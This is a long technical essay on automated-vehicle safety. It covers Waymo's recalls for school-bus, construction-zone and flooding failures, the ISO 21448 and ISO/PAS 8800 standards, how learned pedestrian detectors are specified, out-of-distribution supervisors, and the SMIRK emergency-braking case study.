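Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, about a week after it had deployed the release widely. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue an urgent update and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It did not decide to issue a recall until 2 December. When a company owns its cars and updates them remotely, a recall is mainly a legal filing and may come after the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to this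 behaviour.

By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, the car started moving while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, as The Robot Report found in the district's letter. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

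On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

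This was the same violation with a different cause. The recall had changed which rule took priority, but here the car could not confidently identify what it had detected, and the person who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty got it wrong. "Passing a stopped school bus" therefore covers at least two types of hazard. A repair that removes one cause may leave the others in place, so the heavy-tail calculation, which assumes perfect repairs, seems too favorable.

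In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update, but that alone does not prove that the update failed. The repair ended about two months after the faulty release was widely deployed, and the inquiry opened almost a year later. At a constant rate, most incidents would have fallen in the longer period, and even a considerable improvement could leave a majority there. Waymo reported no citations since March 2026. However, the incidents show that the repair had not solved the problem for the children in Austin that winter. The agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

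The total rate of harm may have been low throughout. Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if this is correct, it did not satisfy the school district or NHTSA. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA looks for behaviour it can link to a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed that behaviour against the vehicle's overall safety.

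### Closed lanes, floodwater and a police officer

Waymo's problems with road works followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

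A fleet also differs from the calculation, as the dates show, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A hazard may therefore occur several times within hours, before anybody can fix it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on the 25th. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed to three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall over cars driving into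 closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy on 20 November, so the June update had evidently not been enough.

Road works are a familiar hazard. Koopman and Widen's 2024 paper lists robotaxis that dragged emergency tape down the street and one that drove into wet concrete. It also describes a lane that looks open but that a robotaxi should not use, because the lanes beside it have "road closed" signs. The arrangement of cones may be new each time, but the hazard had already been described in print for two years.

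Waymo filed a second recall in November, about people who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. This is closer to what Koopman means by a surprise. Any list of scenarios would include an officer at a junction, but probably not an officer who is hidden from view halfway through the manoeuvre. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November.

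In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep, and drove in at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The specified response was at fault, so better detection alone would not have helped. Waymo restricted the service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from high-speed roads that might flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

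The interim restriction does not depend on what the floodwater looks like or how the car would respond to it, so it covers many related hazards at once, including some that no engineer has imagined. However, it leaves more gaps in the robotaxi service when it rains, and it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be.

### Rare hazards that never reach a recall

In nearly all of these cases, the car met a familiar object. But recalls are weak evidence that the tail is not very heavy and that manufacturers mainly need to handle ordinary things better. NHTSA usually acts on patterns, and a hazard that occurs once in 100 million kilometres takes a long time to form one. Of the 1,000 types in the earlier example, only about five would occur more than once in 10 million kilometres. A regulator that waits for a repetition would see those five and miss the 90 or so that occurred once.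 Manufacturers can do better, because their own records include these single events.

A person assisting the car remotely does not need a list of hazards. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. If the car with 1,000 hazard types recognises that it needs help in 80% of its hazardous situations, and the assistant answers correctly in 95% of those, together they would prevent 76% of the hazardous events. Repairing every type seen in 10 million kilometres would prevent about 10%.

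The Waymo cases show how both figures can fall short. The cars that drove past the ramp signs in Phoenix did not recognise the closure, and the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer. Remote assistance also takes too long to help when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car, though a car waiting at a school bus has time for it.

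## Whether a learned detector has a specification to be insufficient

When a car fails to recognise something, its manufacturer has to find out whether the specification was insufficient or the technology fell short. If the detector learned from labelled pictures, it is not obvious that these are two different findings. Suppose a camera detector misses a person crossing the road in a bear costume at carnival, and none of the training pictures shows anybody in costume. The difficulty then has four steps:

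1. The miss reveals an insufficiency of specification only if there is a specification that leaves this person out.
2. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.
3. The labelled pictures therefore serve as the specification.
4. The pictures contain no costumes, so engineers can equally well say that the specification has a gap or that the detector performs badly on unfamiliar people.

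If this is right, ISO 21448 still covers the accident, because it covers both kinds of insufficiency. But the manufacturer could not use the distinction between them to work out what to repair.

### Testing the steps

An incomplete specification is enough for the first step, because ISO allows for one and counts derived requirements and recorded assumptions as part of it. The developers of a detector have many of these, such as a list of classes, a maximum distance and a required detection rate. They also have written instructions for the labellers who draw the boxes, which might explain whether a person on a scooter or a face on a poster counts as a pedestrian. If the instructions include people in costume, the specification covers the bear, but the collection of pictures does not meet it. If the instructions do not mention costumes and half of the labellers leave out people wearing them,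 the specification has a gap in the ordinary sense.

The second step is plausible for written rules, as the discussion of ISO 26262 showed. One reason, given in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), is that a "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon to a system that receives an image as pixel values, and exists at a different level of description. But people can look at almost any picture and say whether it contains a pedestrian. Their judgement amounts to a function *f* that assigns the right answer to each picture. Engineers cannot write *f* down, but they can find its value for a particular picture by asking a person.

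The labelled pictures are then only a sample of the specification, so the third step is false as it stands. If they were the specification itself, no label could be wrong, and a detector that boxed every dustbin labelled as a pedestrian would be correct. Engineers correct such labels, so they must be judging them by some other standard. The third step still leaves a practical problem, because training and most testing use only the sample, and nobody notices during development what is missing from it.

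### Errors from data and errors from the model

The fourth step depends on whether engineers can separate a gap in the data from a limit of the model. Machine learning theory seems to offer a way. Training searches a family of functions for one close to *f*, and Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that can arise:

- The approximation error is the distance between *f* and the closest function in the family. A detector that responded only to colour could never tell a brown coat from a tree trunk, however many pictures it learned from.
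- The estimation error is the distance between that closest function and the best one that the training set allows. Missing bear costumes belong here.
- The optimisation error is the distance between the best function the training set allows and the one that training actually finds, for example because engineers stopped it too early.

The same missed detection can be both a gap in the specification, if attributed to the estimation error, and a limit of performance, if attributed to one of the other two errors. Engineers could add 500 pictures of people in costume and retrain the same model. If it then finds the bear, the data were at fault. But a larger model trained on the original pictures might also have found the bear, by its upright walk. Both diagnoses would then be correct, much as a radar's short range can be both a property of the device and a poor choice of device.

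Nobody can compute the three distances for a pedestrian detector either, because that would require knowing *f* for every possible picture. Engineers can only compare detectors on more labelled pictures, which may also lack the next unusual pedestrian.

The fourth step is partly right, since a single miss may have no unique diagnosis. But engineers do not have to choose between the two diagnoses at random, because the labelling instructions and the result of retraining are evidence about which repair will work.

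### A clear requirement for the whole car

One reply to the argument is that the car's specification is the one that matters. A manufacturer could require that the car be able to stop if a person at the kerb steps into the road. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. Suppose the person in the bear costume is standing at the kerb 15 metres ahead. A car that has classified the person as a statue and kept driving at 50 km/h could not stop in time if the person stepped out, although it could from 30 km/h.

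At vehicle level, the miss is a performance insufficiency, because the specification covered this situation and the car did not do what the specification required. Nobody needs a pixel-level definition of a pedestrian to judge this, since any witness can see that there was a person in the costume.

This does not define what the supplier of the detector should build, though. The car can follow the rule only if it recognises people. A more cautious rule, to slow down for every upright object at the kerb, would make it drive slowly past lamp posts. Salay and Czarnecki also mention a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which of them is a person. Recognising people also helps with planning, because a pedestrian's next movement is harder to predict than that of an object governed only by simple physical laws.

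### Rules that cover part of the task

Engineers can also write down the part of the detector's task that they are able to specify. The conditions about limbs and height described earlier are one kind of partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki describe another kind, the invariant, which is a change to the input that must not change the output. If *F* is the detector's answer and *g* the change, the requirement is

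*F(g(I)) = F(I)* for every image *I*.

For example, *g* might move the content of a picture one pixel to the right, or add snow. Suppose engineers shift 1,000 unlabelled pictures by one pixel and the answer changes for 12 of them. In each of these 12 pairs, one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody has checked which. Unlike a training set, the rule applies to pictures that nobody has labelled or taken yet.

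Partial specifications are useful at several stages. Engineers can penalize violations of a rule in the loss function during training, generate test images from the rule, or check the detector's output against it while the car is driving. Context can supply further rules, such as that a figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin.

Such rules can themselves be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki describe "A pedestrian is less than eight feet tall" as true with high likelihood, but a carnival may have people on stilts. If the software discards every detection taller than eight feet, it will miss a stilt walker that the detector correctly found. This is clearly an insufficiency of specification, even though the system uses a learned detector, because someone wrote a rule that is false for some people.

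For whatever the rules leave open, Salay and Czarnecki want a specification of the data that requires coverage of all kinds of input, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. They divide the missing examples into two groups. "Known unknowns" are similar enough to existing pictures for software to derive their labels automatically, such as a street scene to which the software has added snow. The rest are "unknown unknowns". For these they suggest searching for rare cases, especially near the boundary of the class, or arguing that the cases that matter for safety are very probably known unknowns.

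### Human eyesight as the standard

An invariant needs limits, because software can add so much frost to a picture that the car in it disappears, and a detector can't reasonably be expected to find it then. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at the point where people begin to fail.

They first needed to measure how much a picture has changed for a human viewer. To do this, they subtracted an existing index of visual quality from 1. The index is 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as visible information disappears, so a change of 0 means no visible loss and a change close to 1 means that almost no visible information is left.

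About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered pictures for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. For frost, people's accuracy began to fall significantly at a change of 0.84, so the first requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with changes of up to 0.84 as on the originals. The second requirement, for consistency, is that frost with changes of up to 0.91 must not make the model change its answers more often than a barely visible alteration does. Engineers can check the second requirement without labels.

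Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classification models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This did not surprise them, since the models had not been trained on the full range of changes that people tolerate. But the test is also very strict. ResNet50, a widely used model, was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. Given the spread between test batches, its accuracy on noisy pictures would have had to be about one point higher to pass. With that spread, even a perfect score on them would have failed, because its accuracy on clean pictures was already above 99.5%. The batches had 50 pictures each, and larger ones would reduce the spread.

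The accuracy requirement compares a model's accuracy on altered pictures only with its own accuracy on the originals. In one illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 labels one of three original pictures and a third of the brightened ones correctly, so it satisfies the requirement. A manufacturer therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy on ordinary pictures. The limits also depend on the kind of picture. For a second collection with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with pictures like those from its own camera. The experiment concerned classification of single pictures, and Hu and colleagues left object detection to future work.

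The method covers only alterations of a picture, so it sets no requirement for new kinds of people, such as someone in a bear costume. It also sets no requirement beyond the point where human viewers begin to fail, although a car may still be driving in that much frost. The manufacturer has to exclude such conditions from the operational design domain (ODD) or find another sensor for them.

Within its range, however, the method restores the distinction between a performance insufficiency and an insufficient specification, which the argument seemed to remove. A detector that fails at a frost level of 0.6 has a performance insufficiency, because it violates a written requirement. If the manufacturer forgot to include frost, or set the limit too low for its camera, the specification is insufficient.

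### Causes further up the chain

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, approaches the problem from the cause of an error. His model has a chain much like the one in ISO 21448, but it begins earlier, in the training data and the design of the model. For the bear, it might look like this:

1. Nobody specified that the training data should include people in costume. Burton lists such underspecification as a cause.
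2. The trained model does not generalise to them. This is the insufficiency.
3. A person in a bear costume appears in the picture and triggers it.
4. The model overlooks the person. This is an error.
5. Later processing, such as a comparison with radar data, does not catch the error, and the system fails.

On this account, the gap in the specification causes the weak performance, so engineers don't have to choose between them. They can fix either one, or improve the processing that comes afterward. This is harder to see in ISO's definitions, where a triggering condition activates both kinds of insufficiency and neither is defined as the cause of the other.

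Other errors have different causal chains. If most pedestrians in the training pictures are standing on zebra crossings, a detector may learn to respond to the stripes and report people who are not there. Burton traces such false detections to accidental correlations in the data. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same correlation.

Burton writes the requirement on the learned system as a contract,

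*for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))*.

Here *A* is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the car, *M(i)* is the system's output and *G* is what the system guarantees. One contract might be that if a pedestrian is within 40 metres and at least half visible, the system reports them within five frames. Since nobody can prove this for all inputs, Burton requires only that it hold with a minimum probability, and infers from tests and other evidence that it does. He wants the "leap of faith" in this inference to be as small as possible.

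The contract makes it easier to assign blame. If the bear was 60 metres away, the supplier met the contract, and 40 metres may have been too short for the car's speed. If the bear was 20 metres away, the detector did not meet it. But the contract's assumptions still use the word "pedestrian" without defining it. Burton observes that developers must refine such terms and argue that the requirements are free of significant insufficiencies, but he does not work out that argument in his paper.

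The argument about the bear applies more to some learned functions than to others, because some are harder to specify. Finding people in a city is harder to specify than reading the number on a speed limit sign, because people vary in open-ended ways and the sign has a short list of right answers. Two related papers examine such differences. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* connects the complexity of the task, the data and the model with uncertainty about the safety requirements, the model's performance and the safety argument, and treats each of these as a matter of degree. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* locates uncertainty in the environment, in the observations of it, and in the technical system that interprets them. It also reports that researchers made a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function in 2021, because they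 could establish the relevant properties of its environment and its model with high certainty.

Some researchers try to quantify the remaining doubt. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. Its variables include the appropriateness of the data, the robustness of the model and the coverage of the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessors are 70% confident that the training data are complete enough. They give the detector a 95% chance of meeting its requirement if the data are complete enough and a 40% chance if they are not. Their overall confidence is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 79%. This result depends heavily on the 70%, which is also the hardest figure to justify when the missing pictures are of something nobody has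 thought of.

Test results can also create false confidence. In experiments reported in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), Herd and Burton found that single figures for common measures tend to overestimate a model's performance.

### What the two standards ask of the developer

ISO 21448 covers machine learning in an informative annex, so its advice is guidance and not a requirement. The main clauses apply to a learned detector as they do to any other element. The standard leaves the developer to decide what the training data should contain, how accurate the labels must be and which partial specifications to write.

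ISO published a separate document on these matters in 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Like the first version of ISO 21448, it is a Publicly Available Specification. According to Salako and Muhammad, it tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for elements that use artificial intelligence (AI).

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, write in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving "AI safety requirements" from several sources. These include the requirements on the surrounding system, a definition of the possible inputs, general properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

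The data have their own lifecycle, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance. Developers must link each AI safety requirement to requirements on the data set, and vice versa. For instance, a requirement to detect people in costume at up to 40 metres might lead to a data requirement for 2,000 pictures of such people, by day and by night. The missing bears would then be a defect in the data, measured against a written requirement. Without such a requirement, the gap would be in the requirements themselves.

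ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a safety analysis of the AI system, which has to identify faults and "AI errors" that could violate the requirements, find their causes, and support countermeasures. A countermeasure can be a change to the model, the data or the requirements. An error in the output may therefore lead engineers back to a missing requirement, as in Burton's chain.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a level 2 system for hands-free driving on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, and the system offers to take over the steering. Their hazard analysis under ISO 26262 assigns this case no integrity level, because the driver is responsible for using the function in the right place. Under ISO 21448 they still find a risk that needs assessing, because people could be severely injured and drivers could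 not always prevent the accident. A detector can therefore fall outside the stricter software rules of ISO 26262 and still need a SOTIF analysis.

They then derive requirements for the software that recognises the ODD. Among other things, its accuracy must fall by less than one percentage point when the satellite position is off by up to five metres, and must not differ by more than two points between urban, suburban and rural areas. It must compute its confidence at least five times a second and request a safe state if the confidence drops below 0.80.

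Such figures need careful interpretation. One requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five a second, the software makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. If each counts, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in that time, but the second limit permits only one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list of requirements only as a proof of concept, and recommend tightening them until the measured risk satisfies the acceptance criterion. They mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible criterion. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting that criterion would require that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications cause an undesired event.

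The example is also easy to specify, because a map shows whether the car was on the motorway. Developers have no comparable reference for who counts as a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 gives them a place to record what the detector should recognise and what data that requires, but they still have to think of the costumes pedestrians might wear, choose the figures and justify both.

### Models that learn to drive from end to end

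An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, so it may not have a separate detector to write a requirement for. Salay and Czarnecki left such models out of their 2018 method.

Training data can also specify something other than the intended function. If a model learns by imitating recorded drivers, the "label" on a picture is what the driver did next, whether or not that was a good idea. If many of the drivers rolled through stop signs, the model will learn to do so too. The car will then break traffic rules that its manufacturer presumably wanted it to follow.

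A model trained to imitate good drivers can still learn to drive badly. Suppose there is a box in the middle of a wide lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. A common loss function is the average squared distance between the model's path and the driver's. Always passing on the left gives a loss of (0² + 3²)/2 = 4.5, while driving straight at the box gives 1.5² = 2.25. Driving at the box therefore minimises the loss, although no driver did it. The loss function is the engineers' explicit statement of what counts as good driving, and here it is mistaken, so even a model without a separate detector can have an insufficient specification. The engineers can correct it by choosing a loss function that allows for several acceptable paths.

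Most of the notions in ISO 21448 still apply to the whole vehicle. The manufacturer can specify that the car must leave room for people at the kerb and must not brake without cause, and it can restrict the ODD. Hazardous behaviour and harm are as visible as before. Acceptance criteria and validation targets concern what the car does per kilometre, so they do not depend on how the software is divided. Analysis inside the car becomes harder, because ISO's "output insufficiency" applies only to an element whose output somebody can check. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limit on missed detections has no equivalent if the model does not output its detections.

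A manufacturer can add a monitor that checks the planned manoeuvre. In Salako and Muhammad's example, intervention is correct exactly when continuing would violate a safety condition written in advance. Such a condition can be easy to specify, as with a minimum stopping distance. But the monitor needs the positions of the relevant objects, so the car still needs a detector. A programmed detector for solid obstacles may be enough for a box in the lane, but for the bear at the kerb, the monitor would have to account for the possibility that the obstacle starts walking.

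Developers can also train the model to output boxes or predicted paths alongside its steering commands. Engineers can compare these outputs with reality, but a correct box does not prove that the model used it to drive. If the car passes the person in the bear costume at 50 km/h and outputs no box for a person, the model may have failed to recognise one, or its steering and braking may depend on features that the box does not show. Engineers may be certain that the car should have slowed down but not know whether to collect more pictures of people in costumes or more recordings of drivers slowing down for them.

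## Whether scenarios describe the failures of learned perception

Suppose the developers of the detector that missed the person in the bear costume retrain it with pictures of people in costume and test it again. If the car now slows down, the scenario counts as known and non-hazardous. For costumes nobody has thought of, they would hope that the car notices something odd and slows down anyway. This way of working relies on four premises:

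- Engineers can describe what triggered a failure.
- Scenarios that fit the same description give similar results, so a few tests can stand for all of them.
- The system can notice an unfamiliar input.
- A repair leaves other scenarios undisturbed.

A radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends fits most of this well, while the failures of learned detectors are less regular. Engineers can state how tight a bend has to be before the radar loses the car ahead, slightly tighter bends are slightly worse, and widening the field of view does not make the radar fail on straight roads.

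### Small changes in a picture

*Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied the detector YOLO to two 200-by-200-pixel windows of the same photograph. The second window was shifted by one row of pixels, yet YOLO's boxes and scores were very different. If a camera has 752 pixels across a 45-degree view, turning it by 0.06 degrees moves the picture by one pixel. A car constantly makes turns this small, and no driver would consider each one a new situation.

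Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an object out of one picture and pasted it into another. Moving the pasted object slightly sometimes changed an object detector's output for that object and for others elsewhere in the picture. The cause of a missed pedestrian may therefore lie in a part of the scene that an engineer describing the pedestrian would not mention.

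Both studies present selected examples, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) measures how two widely used types of detector perform on original video frames and on frames with natural perturbations, the small changes that occur as a video runs. Mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes, was 12 to 15 points lower on the perturbed frames. The drop was no smaller when the detectors only had to find an object without naming it, so the perturbations affected the boxes as well as the labels. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) lists further work in which networks failed after small rotations and shifts.

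These detectors are old by now, and newer ones may be steadier, but the difficulty for the scenario method would remain even if such failures were much rarer. Suppose a car misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects them in the next, which differs by one row of pixels. The developers can save the first frame, which in a sense describes the trigger perfectly, but only for that one case. To search for the hazard, test a repair or exclude the condition from the ODD, they need to know which other images will fail. A scenario such as "pedestrian crossing in daylight" is too broad for this, because it doesn't separate the two frames.

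However, a car can cope with some missed frames, as in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example. If the failures are scattered, a tracker can bridge most of them, and two drives past the same pedestrian will usually end the same way even though the detector errs in different frames. Similar scenarios can therefore give similar results for the whole car even when they give different results for individual frames. This depends on the rest of the software. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

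### Groups of pictures that fail together

The failures that matter most persist from frame to frame, and engineers also have the best chance of describing them. One method is to generate artificial scenes in which engineers control each attribute separately. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) uses such scenes to find combinations of attributes that a detector handles badly, such as an object of a certain colour at a certain resolution. Engineers can then write these combinations down and test them.

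The groups are narrow, though. In all the examples shown, changing only the colour or only the resolution let the same detector find the object again. Another detector found the object with the original combination. A list of such failures is therefore specific to one detector, and a test with a slightly different colour could miss the problem. The search also finds only groups that depend on attributes someone has chosen to vary.

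Other conditions degrade a detector more gradually. *Robust Onion* (2026) examines detectors that look for whatever a user names in words. Its examples repeatedly halve a picture's resolution, and as the picture gets coarser, one of the detectors, GLIP, stops detecting small objects and puts several neighbouring objects into a single box. Much as with the radar, engineers can describe the condition and expect a worse picture to give a worse result.

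But a condition that looks worse to a person is not always worse for the model. In the driving images that *Robust Onion* examines, cloudy and overcast weather disturbed the models' internal representations more than snow and rain did. An engineer who ranked weather by how hard it is to drive in would test snow first and might not test overcast skies.

### Noticing an unfamiliar picture

Even if nobody has described a failure in advance, the car may be able to detect that its input is unlike the training data. A program that looks for such out-of-distribution input, often called a supervisor, gives each image an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image and takes a precaution, such as warning the driver.

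The simplest anomaly score is one minus the probability the classifier gives its top class, so a probability of 0.98 gives a score of 0.02. This works only if the classifier is less confident on unusual images, but *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that networks can be wrong with high confidence. One alternative is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. For one steering network this took 128 runs per image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

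A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but also rejects more familiar ones. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson and colleagues compared three supervisors on four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The unfamiliar pictures were drawn from Tiny ImageNet (a broader collection of everyday photographs), pictures of house numbers, and random noise. The table gives the share of familiar pictures that the supervisors wrongly rejected when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Each range spans the three supervisors' results.

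| Classifier | Everyday photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 56–67% | 10–13% | 3–10% |
| VGG16 | 60–72% | 31–67% | 98–100% |
| WRN-28 | 46–52% | 27–43% | 0.5–8% |
| WRN-40 | 58–71% | 28–49% | 20–27% |

The everyday photographs are a hard and slightly unfair test because some of their classes also occur in CIFAR-10. The noise should have been easy, but VGG16 classified it with higher confidence than its own training images. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence of how the supervisor will perform on another, which is a problem because the supervisor is meant for inputs nobody has anticipated.

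A car would need far lower rates of false rejection. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar and that a supervisor catches 95% of these. If it also rejects 46% of ordinary encounters, it will stop the system wrongly about 4,600 times for each unfamiliar encounter. Even if it rejected only 1% of ordinary encounters, it would make about 100 false rejections for every correct one.

A detector may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make a dangerous error on a familiar one. The road sign that set off the emergency brake, for example, could have looked like thousands of others in the training data.

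### SMIRK and the construction worker

*Performance Analysis* covered classifiers on their own. For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a complete pedestrian emergency braking system with a supervisor, and published its safety case, code and data. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is a single-lane country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

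The radar first has to predict a collision within four seconds. The detector, a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters, then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the supervisor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules checks whether it is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks, and it always brakes with full force.

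The supervisor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. It reconstructs familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

The team needed a supervisor because of false alarms. In their hazard analysis, they rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking as less severe, but thought the driver could not counteract it. They therefore allowed the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres but to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 pictures.

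They generated the data by simulating eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with cubes, cones and other shapes that should not trigger the brake. They trained the detector and the supervisor on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and on cylinders. During development, they tested with two other adults in similar clothes. A separate group of engineers then verified the result with the remaining figures, which were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

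These are the errors within 80 metres:

| Pictures | Error | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development test | False detections | 444 | 13 |
| Development test | Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification | Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

A false detection here can also be a box that overlaps too little with a real pedestrian, in which case braking would be right. The supervisor rejected every one of the shapes, as the team had built it to do. It added only 20 misses among more than 100,000 pictures in the development test, but 2,762 in the verification.

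The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. He was the only man in the verification data, and the published counts show that misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, an increase of 2,546. The supervisor had not been trained on anyone dressed like him, so it was arguably right to classify him as unfamiliar, but that classification signaled the car not to brake for him.

All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The miss rate for all pedestrians at that range rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still well within the permitted 7%. But the worker appears in only about a third of these pictures, so the system must have missed him in roughly 8% of the pictures that show him. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but report no such check for the worker.

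In its driving tests, the complete system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25, and in the other two the pedestrian started 20 metres away or less. It also succeeded in slightly altered repetitions. However, only four of the 25 scenarios involved the worker. If the supervisor rejected him in 8% of first encounters, independently each time, the system would still pass all four and their repetitions about half the time. A rejection would also be final, because SMIRK treats a rejected object as an anomaly from then on.

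Borg and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from moving clouds, nothing in the simulated scenes changes unless a script changes it, so the detector learned from a very narrow selection of things that are not pedestrians. They also switched the supervisor off for objects closer than ten metres because it was unreliable there. They found that what the supervisor treats as unfamiliar depends on which part of the picture it examines. Examining the whole picture showed promise for detecting nightfall or fog, but the supervisor had to examine the area around the object to pick out the shapes.

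SMIRK's openness also makes it good evidence for the scenario method. Its pictures are labelled by kind of pedestrian, so anyone can find the problem with the construction worker in the results. That failure can be described plainly, and engineers could look for it in other systems.

### What a change breaks

The supervisor was added to correct false detections, and its effect on missed pedestrians is a measure of the harm such a correction can do. Retraining a detector can have similar side effects that are harder to trace. In a conventional program, engineers can often work out which situations a changed rule affects. A neural network processes every image with largely the same parameters, so adjusting them to recognise a bear costume can change its output for a cyclist.

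Machine learning researchers use the term "negative flip" for a picture that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Overall accuracy does not show how many there are. Suppose a detector improves from 95% to 96% on 10,000 pictures, so that it makes 400 errors instead of 500. It may have corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 300 and made 200 new ones. Engineers can tell which only by running both versions on the same pictures and comparing their answers on each one.

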